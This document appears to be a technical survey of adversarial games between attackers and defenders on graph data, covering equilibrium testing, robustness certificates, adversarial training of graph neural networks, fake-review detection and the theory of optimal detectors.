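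## What happens when attacker and defender are trained against each other on graphs

Two projects trained an attacker and a defender against each other on graphs and reported reaching a Nash equilibrium. Checking this claim requires searching, after training ends, for a strategy that would improve either side's result while the other side's strategy stays fixed.

### How to test a claimed equilibrium

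Suppose training ends with the attacker using a probability distribution $p$ over altered graphs, and the defender using $q$, which may be one model or a mixture of several. Let $L(p,q)$ be the expected loss. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best switch gains $\max_G L(G,q) - L(p,q)$, and the defender's best switch gains $L(p,q) - \min_\theta L(p,\theta)$. Adding them gives the exploitability of the pair:

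$$\text{exploitability} = \max_{G} L(G,q) \;-\; \min_{\theta} L(p,\theta).$$

The value of the game always lies between the defender's worst loss against any permitted graph and the lowest loss that any model could achieve against the attacker's mixture. The difference between these two losses measures how close the players are to equilibrium. The loss that the players actually reached cancels out of this difference, so it can't show how close they are on its own.

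On a real graph, researchers can miss the most damaging changes when they attack the finished model, and the best weights when they train new models against the final attack. Either mistake makes exploitability look smaller than it is. If the strongest attack they find gives a loss of 0.32 and the best new model has a loss of 0.30, exploitability appears to be 0.02, but if the true values are 0.40 and 0.10, it is 0.30. An experiment that finds no gain therefore doesn't prove a claimed equilibrium, although a large gain would refute it.

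A flat training curve is even weaker evidence. In the two-edge game, the players who keep switching produce the damage sequence 6, 0, 4, 0. Recording the damage only after the defender's moves would give a flat line at 0, although the value of the game is 2.4. A curve can also level off because the algorithm takes smaller and smaller steps, as the attack of Xu and colleagues does.

### What a robustness certificate can prove

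Proving that exploitability is small requires an upper bound on the defender's worst loss and a lower bound on every model's loss against the attacker. Robustness certificates provide the upper bound. If a certificate shows that 70% of nodes keep their correct label on every permitted graph, the defender's worst loss is at most 30%.

Gosch and colleagues use a certificate called sparse smoothing. It makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.01. The model classifies the node in every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

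Suppose the attacker adds one edge. Before the attack, 99% of the copies lack that edge, and afterwards 60% do. In the worst case for the defender, every vote for the winning label comes from copies without the edge. The label's share of the vote is then multiplied by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. If the label started with more than 82.5% of the vote, it still has a majority, so no single added edge can change the prediction. By the same reasoning, the label needs about 99% of the vote to be safe from any three added edges, and about 96% to be safe from any five deleted ones.

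Gosch and colleagues applied this certificate to several models on Citeseer, a citation network, using 100,000 random copies and a 95% confidence level. Their best models came from adversarial training of GPRGNN, a network that learns how much to rely on neighbours at each distance. Without an attack, one of these classified 72.3% of nodes correctly, and the certificate covered 69.1% against any three added edges. Its worst loss for that budget is therefore in a narrow range, between 27.7% and 30.9%.

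The same certificate is almost useless for an ordinary GCN. The GCN's accuracy on the random copies is only 38.3%, and the certificate covers 1.7% of nodes against three added edges, so the worst loss could be anywhere from 61.7% to 98.3%. Three edges is also a tiny budget compared with the attacks in the same paper, which could change a number of edges equal to up to 25% of those the target nodes have.

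### The missing lower bound

The second number is much harder to determine because it concerns every model the defender could have used. If the loss covers a fixed set of nodes with known labels, a large enough network can usually memorise them, making the lowest possible loss zero. It is more useful to ask how well a model could do on new nodes, which depends on the probability distribution the nodes come from.

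If the distribution is known, the lower bound can be easy to calculate. Suppose there are two equally common topics, each node has one neighbour, and the model sees only the neighbour's topic. The neighbour shares the node's topic 90% of the time. The attacker can rewire a quarter of the nodes so that the neighbour's topic changes.

If the attacker rewires nodes at random, the neighbour's topic is still right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so no model can have an error below 30%. A model that always trusts the neighbour has an error of at most 35%, because the attacker can add 25 percentage points to the original 10%. The exploitability of this pair of strategies is therefore 35 − 30 = 5 percentage points. If the attacker instead rewires only nodes whose neighbour had the right topic, the neighbour is right 65% of the time. The lower bound rises to 35%, equal to the upper bound,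 so the two strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

Nobody knows the distribution behind a real citation network, and training one deep network against the attack doesn't rule out a better model. For the convex graph model of Torkamani and Lowd, a dual problem can give a lower bound, but no practical equivalent exists for deep networks.

The attacker can always choose to do nothing, so the value of the game is at least the lowest error that any model could have on the clean graph. In their main comparison, Gosch and colleagues report clean accuracy of up to 75.7% on Citeseer. If no model could do better, and ignoring sampling error, the value of the game with three added edges would be between 24.3% and 30.9%. But a better model may exist, so 24.3% is only a guess at the lower end.

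### CD-GAME: two players editing one network

Niu and colleagues study attacks on community detection with a framework called CD-GAME. They first train a GCN to divide a network into communities while cutting few edges. They then fix the GCN's weights and have the attacker and defender take turns editing the network.

Each player has an edge mask, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of nodes within that player's reach. The player flips the pairs with the highest numbers, up to a budget, adding an edge where there is none and deleting it where there is one. The two players try to minimise different losses:

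$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\min_{i,j \in C^+} \mathrm{KL}(C_i \,\|\, C_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2}{2\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

$C^+$ is the set of target nodes to be hidden, $C_i$ is the GCN's probability distribution over communities for node $i$, and KL measures how different two distributions are. The attacker is trained to make even the two most similar targets have different distributions. In the defender's loss, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the signal, a number attached to node $i$. This loss is lower when linked nodes have similar signals. It has no term for the targets or the communities, so the game is not zero-sum, and the defender can reach its optimum while the attacker succeeds.

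The attacker leads, so it should take into account how the defender will respond. Write $a$ for the attacker's mask and $d$ for the defender's. The implicit function theorem gives the effect of changing $a$ when $d$ adjusts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_a}{da} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_a}{\partial a} - \Big(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial d\,\partial a}\Big)^{\top}\Big(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial d^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_a}{\partial d}.$$

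Niu and colleagues print $\partial\mathcal{L}_a/\partial a$ as the last factor instead of $\partial\mathcal{L}_a/\partial d$, in both the main text and the pseudocode. For example, let $a$ and $d$ be single numbers, with $\mathcal{L}_d = (d-a)^2$ and $\mathcal{L}_a = a^2 - 2d$. The defender always sets $d = a$, so the attacker's loss becomes $a^2 - 2a$, which is lowest at $a = 1$. The correct formula gives a gradient of $2a - 2$, which leads the attacker there. The printed formula gives $4a$, which leads the attacker to $a = 0$, where it would also go if it ignored the defender. The error may be a misprint that isn't in the program.

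A second problem is that if each signal $x_i$ is fixed, the defender's loss is a weighted sum over edges, so its second derivative with respect to the defender's edits is zero and has no inverse. Adding an edge could also never lower the loss, yet in an illustration by Niu and colleagues, the defender adds back an edge that the attacker deleted. Either the signals change with the graph, or the defender in that illustration is not playing a best response to this loss.

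They measured success on six datasets with two hiding scores. The first, M1, is

$$M1 = \frac{(\text{communities that contain a target}) - 1}{(K-1)\times(\text{most targets in any one community})},$$

where $K$ is the number of communities. The score is 0 if all targets are in one community and 1 if each is in a different community and every community contains one. On the co-author network DBLP, there were ten communities and ten targets at a time. If the targets occupied three communities with at most six in any one, the score would be 3.7%, and with four communities it would be 5.6%. The differences in the table therefore correspond to fairly small changes in how the targets are spread.

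| M1 (%) | Clean | Attack alone | After defence | CD-GAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 3.61 | 6.06 | 3.58 | 4.54 |
| Cora | 3.25 | 3.82 | 3.32 | 3.58 |
| Photos | 6.91 | 8.11 | 7.02 | 7.69 |
| Citeseer | 5.37 | 6.33 | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| Flickr | 4.63 | 7.18 | 4.87 | 6.13 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 3.88 | 5.73 | 3.94 | 4.69 |

An attacker who ignores the defender loses nearly all of its gain once the defender responds, while the attacker in CD-GAME keeps 38% to 65%. The second score, which measures how many other nodes share communities with the targets, follows the same pattern. Niu and colleagues explain that the attacker in CD-GAME chooses edges that are less effective but better camouflaged. In their illustration, it makes two such edits instead of one obvious one, and the defender's response doesn't undo them.

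This is good evidence that the attack changes when both sides train together, but it doesn't show that they reached an equilibrium. The theorem proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists using only the fact that both players have finitely many possible edits, so it would hold for any losses. The theorem doesn't cover the training algorithm, which uses only the sign of each gradient. With a constant step size, a mask value therefore can't settle unless its gradient becomes exactly zero, although the list of selected edges may stop changing.

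Niu and colleagues did not retrain either player to find its best response to the other. To test for a Nash equilibrium, they would have to fix each player's final edits in turn and search again for the other's best edits. To test for a Stackelberg equilibrium, they would have to try other attacks and let the defender respond to each. The score of 4.54% on DBLP shows that anticipating the defender helps the attacker, but a better-planned attack might score higher.

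### Nash-Detect: fake reviews and combined detectors

Dou and colleagues describe their review-spam detector, Nash-Detect, as a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The graph links accounts to the products they review. The attacker mixes five ways of posting fake reviews, and the defender combines five existing detectors. The payoff is an estimate, based on earlier research on Yelp, of the extra revenue that undetected reviews bring to the products. Reviews from established accounts count for more in this estimate.

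The table gives this payoff on the YelpChi dataset when each side uses a single option. The three detectors other than GANG and Fraudar do worse than GANG against every attack. Four of the attacks use established accounts, while Singleton uses new accounts that post once each.

| Attack | GANG | Fraudar |
|---|---|---|
| IncBP | 4.8916 | 1.4203 |
| IncDS | 4.9010 | 4.8959 |
| IncPR | 4.9010 | 3.0716 |
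| Random | 4.9010 | 4.8962 |
| Singleton | 0.5300 | 0.5771 |

If these attacks and detectors were the only options, the game would have a pure Nash equilibrium, with the attacker using Random and the defender using Fraudar. Random gets 4.8962 against Fraudar. No other attack gets more against Fraudar, and no other detector holds Random to less, so choosing a detector at random would not help the defender.

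Nash-Detect can still improve on this because it removes the 1% of reviews with the highest weighted sum of the detectors' suspicion scores. Each set of weights is a new pure strategy that the table doesn't include. But the weights therefore aren't probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with a single set of weights.

Training ran for 50 rounds on each of three Yelp datasets. In each round, the attacker posted fake reviews using its current mixture of methods, then favoured the methods that had worked. The defender adjusted its weights to reduce the cost of the reviews it had missed. The weights changed smoothly and the defender's training loss levelled off, but the attacker's preferences among its four stronger methods kept fluctuating. Such fluctuations can occur near a mixed equilibrium, where several attacks are equally good, but also far from one. The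 combined detector's results stayed better than any single detector's worst result, but this is a weak test because those worst results were all about 4.9.

Dou and colleagues then tested the finished detector with new accounts. It gave the attacker the lowest average payoff on two datasets, but Fraudar did better on the third, YelpZip. The attacker in this test chose among the five methods with equal probability, so it used Singleton a fifth of the time. According to the YelpChi table, an attacker who mixed the methods evenly against Fraudar would get about 2.97 on average, while one who chose the best method would get 4.90. The attacker was therefore not playing a new best response to the finished detector, and Dou and colleagues did not retrain the detector against a final attack.

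Their game also does not penalize the defender for false alarms, because human inspectors are supposed to catch them. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that a real spammer may use a method that training did not include.

### A link-prediction game in which the attacker does reply

*Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik, 2019) describes a game in which the attacker's reply is easier to compute. An analyst, such as a police investigator, observes part of a social network and tries to infer missing links. Two people with many common neighbours are likely to know each other. The attacker wants to hide one link and can delete observed edges to make its two ends look unrelated.

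The analyst moves first by choosing some observations to make reliable, for instance by confirming a relationship through several interviews. The attacker sees this choice and can't alter those observations. The analyst doesn't know which link the attacker wants to hide or exactly what the network looks like. This makes it a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader has only a probability distribution over the follower's private information.

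If $w$ is a common neighbour of the two people, the attacker can stop it from counting by deleting either of the edges that connect it to them. When the similarity score is the number of common neighbours, the two deletions are equally good for the attacker, but one may damage the analyst's other predictions more. Protecting only one edge doesn't keep $w$ as a common neighbour, because the attacker can delete the other, so the analyst usually has to protect edges in pairs.

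The attacker can easily minimise the similarity of the hidden link, but the game's tie-breaking rule also requires finding, among all equally good attacks, the one that harms the analyst least. Zhou and colleagues prove that finding this attack is NP-hard and simplify the problem by assuming that each deletion does separate damage. Under this assumption, they can compute the attacker's reply exactly and choose the analyst's observations by integer programming or by a faster ranking method.

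Tests of the method used synthetic networks of 500 nodes and 2,000 simulated attacks. About 5,000 observations were relevant to the links the analyst cared about. Making 100 of them reliable (2%) prevented almost 60% of the damage, and making 500 reliable (10%) prevented around 80%. Protecting randomly chosen observations had almost no effect, even at 20%. The attack had raised the analyst's loss by only about 7%, so making 100 observations reliable would leave an increase of about 3%.

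In these tests, the attacker chose its deletions after seeing the finished defence, so they were its best response to that defence for hiding its own link. The analyst's choice is only approximately optimal, and Zhou and colleagues did not prove how close it is to the optimum. Their tie-breaking rule also favours the analyst, but the defence still limited the damage when they tested a second attacker that broke ties at random.

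### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender's strategy is the classifier's weights. Xu and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora for 1,000 rounds. In each round, the attacker took 20 gradient steps towards a more damaging graph, within a budget of 5% of the edges, and then the defender took one step to improve the weights. They doubled the hidden units from 16 to 32 to give the network more capacity.

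The error under a fresh attack on the finished model fell from 28.0% for ordinary training to 22.0%. The error without an attack barely changed, from 18.2% to 18.1%. On Citeseer, the error under attack fell from 36.0% to 32.2%.

No single training budget was best against every attack budget. When Xu and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 10%, the model trained for 5% had an error of 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for ordinary training, so its advantage almost disappeared. Training for 20% gave better protection against large attacks, but it raised the clean error to 21.3% and the error under a 5% attack to 26.5%.

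Xu and colleagues also studied the reverse order, in which the attacker moves first and the defender retrains. They point out that the two problems need not have the same answer because the loss isn't convex in the weights, and they prove that the attacker can't do better by moving first than by moving second. In their experiments, however, the error was higher when the attacker moved first (30.8%) than when the defender did (22.0%). The proof concerns exact solutions and the training loss, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that the retrained weights were far from a best reply. Xu and colleagues warn that those weights could be suboptimal.

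Gosch and colleagues later separated adversarial training from self-training and found that self-training accounted for most of the reported gains. Xu and colleagues had used both techniques, with a first model labelling all the unlabelled nodes and a second model learning from those labels. The first model had used the clean graph, so its labels passed information about the clean test nodes to the second. Adversarial training without self-training could even make a GCN less robust. When GPRGNN was trained with both techniques and a very strong attacker, its accuracy hardly changed under any attack tested, because it had memorised which features went with which label and could classify nodes without using the edges.

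They therefore repeated the experiment with test nodes that were absent during training. GPRGNN first processes each node's own features, giving a table of numbers $H$, and then combines information from neighbours at different distances:

$$\text{prediction} = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\, S^k H\Big).$$

$S$ averages over immediate neighbours, so $S^k$ reaches nodes $k$ steps away. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a GCN the mixing pattern is fixed, but GPRGNN learns the coefficients $\gamma_k$, so adversarial training can make it rely less on the distances where an attack does the most harm.

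The attack had a budget of 25% of the target nodes' edges, and the number of edges it changed at any node could not exceed half the node's original degree. The table shows accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, attacked | Adversarially trained GPRGNN, clean | Adversarially trained GPRGNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 45.3 | 50.8 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
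| Cora | 79.9 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 15.8 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 33.8 |

These are large improvements, and on four of the six datasets the robust model is also more accurate than the GCN when there is no attack. The architecture also matters. An adversarially trained GCN reached only 56.2% on Citeseer under the same attack, compared with 70.1% for GPRGNN.

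Limiting the attacker's changes per node also affected what the defender learned. On a small example network, a model trained without the limit almost ignored the graph, while one trained with it still used the graph. On Citeseer, of two GPRGNNs trained with and without the limit, each did slightly better than the other against the kind of attack it was trained on.

Both groups ran new attacks on their finished models, which tests only approximately whether the attacker could do better. Akhondzadeh and colleagues have since used an evolutionary attack to show that gradient attacks can miss more damaging graphs, so the models' true accuracies under attack may be lower than measured. Neither group trained a new model against the final attack. Such a model might do better against that attack, even if it did worse against others.

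### Defences that looked stable until the attack adapted

Researchers gave most published defences an even weaker test, using attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the effect on seven defences. They scored robustness by averaging accuracy over a range of attack budgets, scaled so that 0% matches a model that ignores the edges and 100% is perfect accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they used a similar average without the 0% baseline. When the attacks took the defence into account, the scores fell by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

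The 40% drop is a lower limit on what the attacker could gain by switching, since better attacks may exist. The first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another, so some of the apparent stability had lasted only because few people had tried to break the defences.

The defender got a limited chance to respond. Mujkanovic and colleagues adjusted the settings of each defence and of the undefended GCN to make them more robust to the new attacks while keeping their clean accuracy. But they did not look for the best possible model against the final attacks. How well a defence worked depended on the dataset. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust, so the defences showed no sign of a trade-off between the two.

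An attack designed for one defence sometimes worked on others, but in 15 of 16 comparisons the attack designed for the defence being tested did the most damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test that any robust new defence must pass. A weak defence may also pass, and they note that SVD-GCN would have partly passed without the graphs made for it.

Researchers still use this collection. *GPromptShield* (2026) proposes a defence for pre-trained graph models that users adapt to new tasks, and its evaluation includes about 2,700 of these test cases, with budgets of up to 15%. Because the graphs predate the defence, passing these tests can't show that it withstands a best reply.

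### Recent experiments

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) extends adaptive attacks to five graph transformers, networks in which a node can use information from distant nodes as well as its neighbours. Some were even more fragile than ordinary graph neural networks, but adversarial training with the new attacks made them much more robust. As with GPRGNN, adversarial training seems to work better when the architecture is flexible.

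The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues shows how much test conditions can affect such results. They found that many earlier comparisons had included too few well-connected target nodes, which are harder to attack, and had tested new attacks under more favourable conditions than old ones. They also computed one gradient attack both on a substitute model and directly on the defended model, and found only marginal differences. This does not necessarily conflict with the 40% drop that Mujkanovic and colleagues found, because their attacks also worked around the particular mechanism of each defence, a step Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out.

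Other recent methods replace the attack search with a second neural network. In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a generator network learns to produce harmful changes to features, edges, weights or internal representations, while the classifier learns to withstand them. This avoids a slow gradient attack in every round. For feature changes, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\beta\; L\big(X + \Delta_\beta(X),\,\theta\big),$$

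where $\beta$ are the generator's weights, $\theta$ are the classifier's, and $\Delta_\beta(X)$ is a change of limited size to the features $X$. The attacker now chooses weights instead of changes, so it can use only the changes that some version of the generator would produce. Even an exact equilibrium of this game might not survive an attack of the same size from outside that set.

*AdvSynGNN* (2026) defines its goal by the worst change the generator can produce for each node separately. This is stricter than a real attack in one respect, because a real attacker must use a single altered graph against all nodes at once. But it does not protect against damaging changes that the generator never makes. An independent attack on the finished classifier would reveal that weakness, and training a new classifier against the finished generator would test the defender's side.

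## What would make a detector ideal

"Ideal" can mean at least four things when applied to a detector:

- An error-free detector flags every adversarial change and nothing else.
- The most powerful test catches the largest share of attacks from one known attack distribution, among all detectors that stay within a chosen rate of false alarms.
- A worst-case detector has the smallest loss against whichever permitted attack hurts it most.
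- An equilibrium detector is the defender's half of a Nash equilibrium.

These definitions require the defender to know different things. To build the most powerful test, the defender must know how often the attacker makes each change. A worst-case detector requires only a list of the permitted attacks, while an equilibrium detector also requires knowing what the attacker wants.

### When a detector can be free of error

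Suppose a detector uses one number for each node, the count of neighbours whose features differ strongly from the node's own. The attack adds one such neighbour to each node, so it raises every count by one.

| Dissimilar neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked nodes | 0% | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

A count of 0 proves that the node is clean, and a count of 4 proves an attack. Counts of 1, 2 and 3 occur in both rows, so every rule based on the count will sometimes be wrong. An error-free detector exists only if clean and attacked data never look the same.

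Even a detector that sees the whole graph may be unable to identify an attack. If an author could have made the same citation that the attacker faked, the genuine and fake histories produce the same graph, and no detector can tell them apart, however much computing power it has. A perfect score on a test set may only mean that the test attacks were crude.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ on clean data and $p_1(x)$ its probability under a known attack. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all cases are attacks. If the detector flags $x$, it is wrong whenever the case is clean, which adds $(1-\pi)\,p_0(x)$ to its error. If it doesn't flag $x$, it adds $\pi\, p_1(x)$. The detector with the least total error picks the smaller of the two for every $x$, so it flags $x$ when

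$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and a rule of this form is a likelihood-ratio test. With equal priors, meaning that half of all cases are attacks, the test flags whatever is more likely under attack than on clean data, and its error is

$$\tfrac12\sum_x \min\big(p_0(x),\,p_1(x)\big).$$

The total variation distance between the two distributions is $TV = \tfrac12\sum_x |p_0(x)-p_1(x)|$. For any two numbers, $|a-b| = a+b-2\min(a,b)$. Both distributions add up to 1, so $TV = 1-\sum_x\min(p_0(x),p_1(x))$, and therefore

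$$\text{least error at equal priors} \;=\; \frac{1-TV}{2}.$$

The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove this for continuous data too. They also show that $TV$ is the largest possible gap between a detector's catch rate and its false-alarm rate.

In the example, the smaller entries of the two rows add up to 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.4, so $TV$ is 0.6 and the least error is 0.2. The best rule flags every node with at least one dissimilar neighbour. It misses no attacks but flags 40% of clean nodes, so its average error is 20%.

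Few defenders could tolerate that many false alarms. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that if the defender caps the false-alarm rate, the most powerful test is again a likelihood-ratio test, with its threshold set so that the false-alarm rate equals the cap. The test may have to randomise at the threshold. In the example, the ratio is 2.4 for a count of 1, 2.5 for a count of 2 and 2 for a count of 3. With a cap of 10%, the most powerful test flags counts of 4, which add no false alarms, and counts of 2, which bring the false-alarm rate to 10%. It catches 30% of attacks. A more natural-looking rule that flags counts of 3 and 4 and half of the counts of 2 has the same false-alarm rate but catches only 27.5%.

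The distance alone would not have predicted this catch rate. As *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) explains, a bound based on total variation limits only the sum of the two error rates. Here it implies that a detector with 10% false alarms must miss at least 30% of attacks, but the best such detector misses 70%. If another attack at the same distance left an unmistakable trace 60% of the time and none otherwise, a detector could catch 60% of those attacks with no false alarms.

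An attacker can also avoid changing the count by replacing one dissimilar neighbour with another and leaving nodes that have none unchanged. The two rows of the table are then identical, so $TV$ is 0 and the least error is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. This limit applies only to detectors that use only the count. A detector that also uses which nodes are connected might do better, since extra information can never reduce the total variation distance.

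### Why an attacker may be unable to imitate clean data

Generative adversarial networks show what happens when one side can imitate the data perfectly. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator network to produce fake samples, such as images, and a discriminator network to estimate the probability that a sample is real. They compare the two to counterfeiters and police. The discriminator $D$ tries to maximise

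$$\sum_x \Big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real samples and $p_g$ is the generator's distribution. (For continuous data, the sum is an integral.) Each $x$ can be treated separately, and setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

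This output is above 1/2 exactly when $x$ is more likely to be real at equal priors, so the optimal discriminator gives the same information as the likelihood ratio. If the attacked nodes in the example were the generator's output, $D^*$ would be 1 for a count of 0, about 0.29 for counts of 1 and 2, 0.33 for a count of 3, and 0 for a count of 4.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere, and neither side can improve. This discriminator is an equilibrium detector, and no other detector would do better, but it is useless for detection. (Their convergence proof lets the generator adjust its distribution directly, which training a network's weights does not do.)

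The generator reaches this point because it is trained only to imitate real data, whereas an attacker on a graph must also do damage. Suppose damage requires an extra dissimilar neighbour, and the attacker adds one to only a share $s$ of its targets. The distance between targets and clean nodes then shrinks from 0.6 to $0.6s$. With $s = 0.5$, the lowest possible error in recognising a target rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The error reaches 0.5 only at $s = 0$, when the attacker does nothing.

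The amount of damage an attacker must give up to blend in depends on what the detector measures. Jo and colleagues tested four simple measures of noticeability, and attackers gave up little damage to blend in on them. A better detector would measure a property that the attacker can't preserve without making the attack harmless.

### One detector against several attacks

The most powerful test can fail badly against an attack it wasn't built for. Suppose the attacker can also benefit by deleting one dissimilar neighbour from each node that has any, as a fraudster might by cutting ties to accomplices. An attacked node then has 0, 1 or 2 dissimilar neighbours with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The rule that flags any node with a dissimilar neighbour now catches only 15% of attacks and still flags 40% of clean nodes.

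The defender could build a separate test for each attack, but the attacker can mix them. Additions push the counts up and deletions push them down, so the two partly cancel out. If 30% of attacks are additions and 70% are deletions, the result is very close to the clean distribution:

| Dissimilar neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
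| Mixture of attacks | 59.5% | 25% | 11% | 3% | 1.5% |

The total variation distance is 0.6 for additions alone and 0.25 for deletions alone, but only 0.025 for the mixture. No detector can have an error below 0.4875 against the mixture, so every detector has an error at least that high against one of the two attacks. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) states the general form of this argument, in which every mixture of permitted attacks gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. The attacker's best mixture gives the highest bound. In a finite problem like this one, von Neumann's theorem guarantees that some detector, possibly a randomized one, achieves this bound.

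More data can help the defender if the attacker can't reproduce the clean distribution exactly. Suppose only additions are possible, and the detector sees ten independent nodes that are either all attacked or all clean. If it flags the group whenever every node has a dissimilar neighbour, it misses no attacks, and the probability that it flags a clean group is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000.

Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, analysed a harder case in which an adversary sees the earlier observations before picking the distribution of the next one. The adversary must pick from one set of distributions if there is an attack and from another if there isn't. Their detector keeps observing until the evidence for one side crosses a threshold. Its errors fall exponentially with the expected number of observations, at rates set by the closest pairs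 of distributions from the two sets. The theorem requires that the sets be convex and not overlap, so no mixture of attacks may look exactly like clean data. Graph detectors also often have only one graph, and its nodes aren't independent.

### When worst-case and equilibrium detectors coincide

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium detector always minimizes the defender's worst-case loss. Let $d^*$ be the equilibrium detector, $a^*$ the equilibrium attack and $L$ the defender's loss. Since $a^*$ is a best reply to $d^*$, no attack against $d^*$ causes a loss above $L(a^*,d^*)$. Since $d^*$ is a best reply to $a^*$, every other detector has a loss of at least $L(a^*,d^*)$ against $a^*$, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as that of $d^*$.

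Conversely, if both players may randomise and each has an optimal strategy, any worst-case detector forms an equilibrium with any attack that secures the value of the game. Without randomisation, this can fail. In the two-edge game, always inspecting strong edges is the defender's best single choice but is not part of any equilibrium.

The two can still coincide when the game isn't zero-sum, as they do in the version of the two-edge game where inspecting camouflaged edges also causes false alarms. The defender's loss from false alarms depends only on what the defender does, so adding it to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's best replies.

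They can differ when the attacker faces a penalty. Suppose that adding a strong edge lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and leaves the defender's unchanged. If the defender inspects each kind of edge half the time, the attacker gets 3 − 1 = 2 from a strong edge and also 2 from a camouflaged one, so the equilibrium detector inspects at these rates. The attacker still adds strong edges 40% of the time, and the expected damage is 2.4.

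But an attacker who doesn't care about the cost, perhaps because it uses stolen accounts, can always add strong edges and do 3 units of damage against the equilibrium detector. The worst-case detector, which inspects strong edges 60% of the time, limits the damage to 2.4 units. Here the defender would be better off with the worst-case detector, because it gives a stronger guarantee and does equally well against the equilibrium attack.

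Neither property makes a detector accurate. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) computed equilibria for a network of 20 sensors under attack. The error probability was 1.8% in one setting and 11.0% in another.

### The price of attacks, detections and false alarms

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out the equilibrium detector for a game with realistic costs. The defender faces an attacker with probability $p$ and a normal user otherwise. A normal user shows the behaviour pattern $v$ with probability $P_N(v)$, while an attacker chooses a pattern. The attacker earns a reward $R(v)$, which it keeps even if the defender catches it, and pays $c_d$ when caught:

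$$U^A = R(v) - c_d\,[v \text{ flagged}], \qquad U^D = -U^A - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,F.$$

$U^A$ and $U^D$ are the attacker's and defender's payoffs, $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm, and $F$ is the probability that the defender flags a normal user. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is the number of normal users per attacker.

The defender can choose any set of patterns to flag, so $n$ patterns give $2^n$ possible classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender does just as well using only thresholds on the attacker's reward, of which there are at most $n+1$. At equilibrium, the defender must flag a more rewarding pattern with at least as high a probability as a less rewarding one, and it can produce any such probabilities by randomizing among thresholds.

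Two conditions determine most of the equilibrium. Write $\beta(v)$ for the probability that the defender flags $v$, and $\alpha(v)$ for the probability that the attacker uses it. If the attacker uses both $v$ and $w$, they must be equally profitable:

$$R(v) - c_d\,\beta(v) = R(w) - c_d\,\beta(w).$$

So if $w$ earns 1 more than $v$, the defender must flag it more often by $1/c_d$. And if the defender flags $v$ only some of the time, flagging it must bring as much in detections as it costs in false alarms:

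$$c_d\,\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,P_N(v).$$

The attacker's probabilities are therefore proportional to those of normal users, but only among the most rewarding patterns. The least and the most rewarding patterns that the attacker uses can deviate from this. The attacker does only part of what the generator does, because it imitates normal behaviour only where the reward is high enough.

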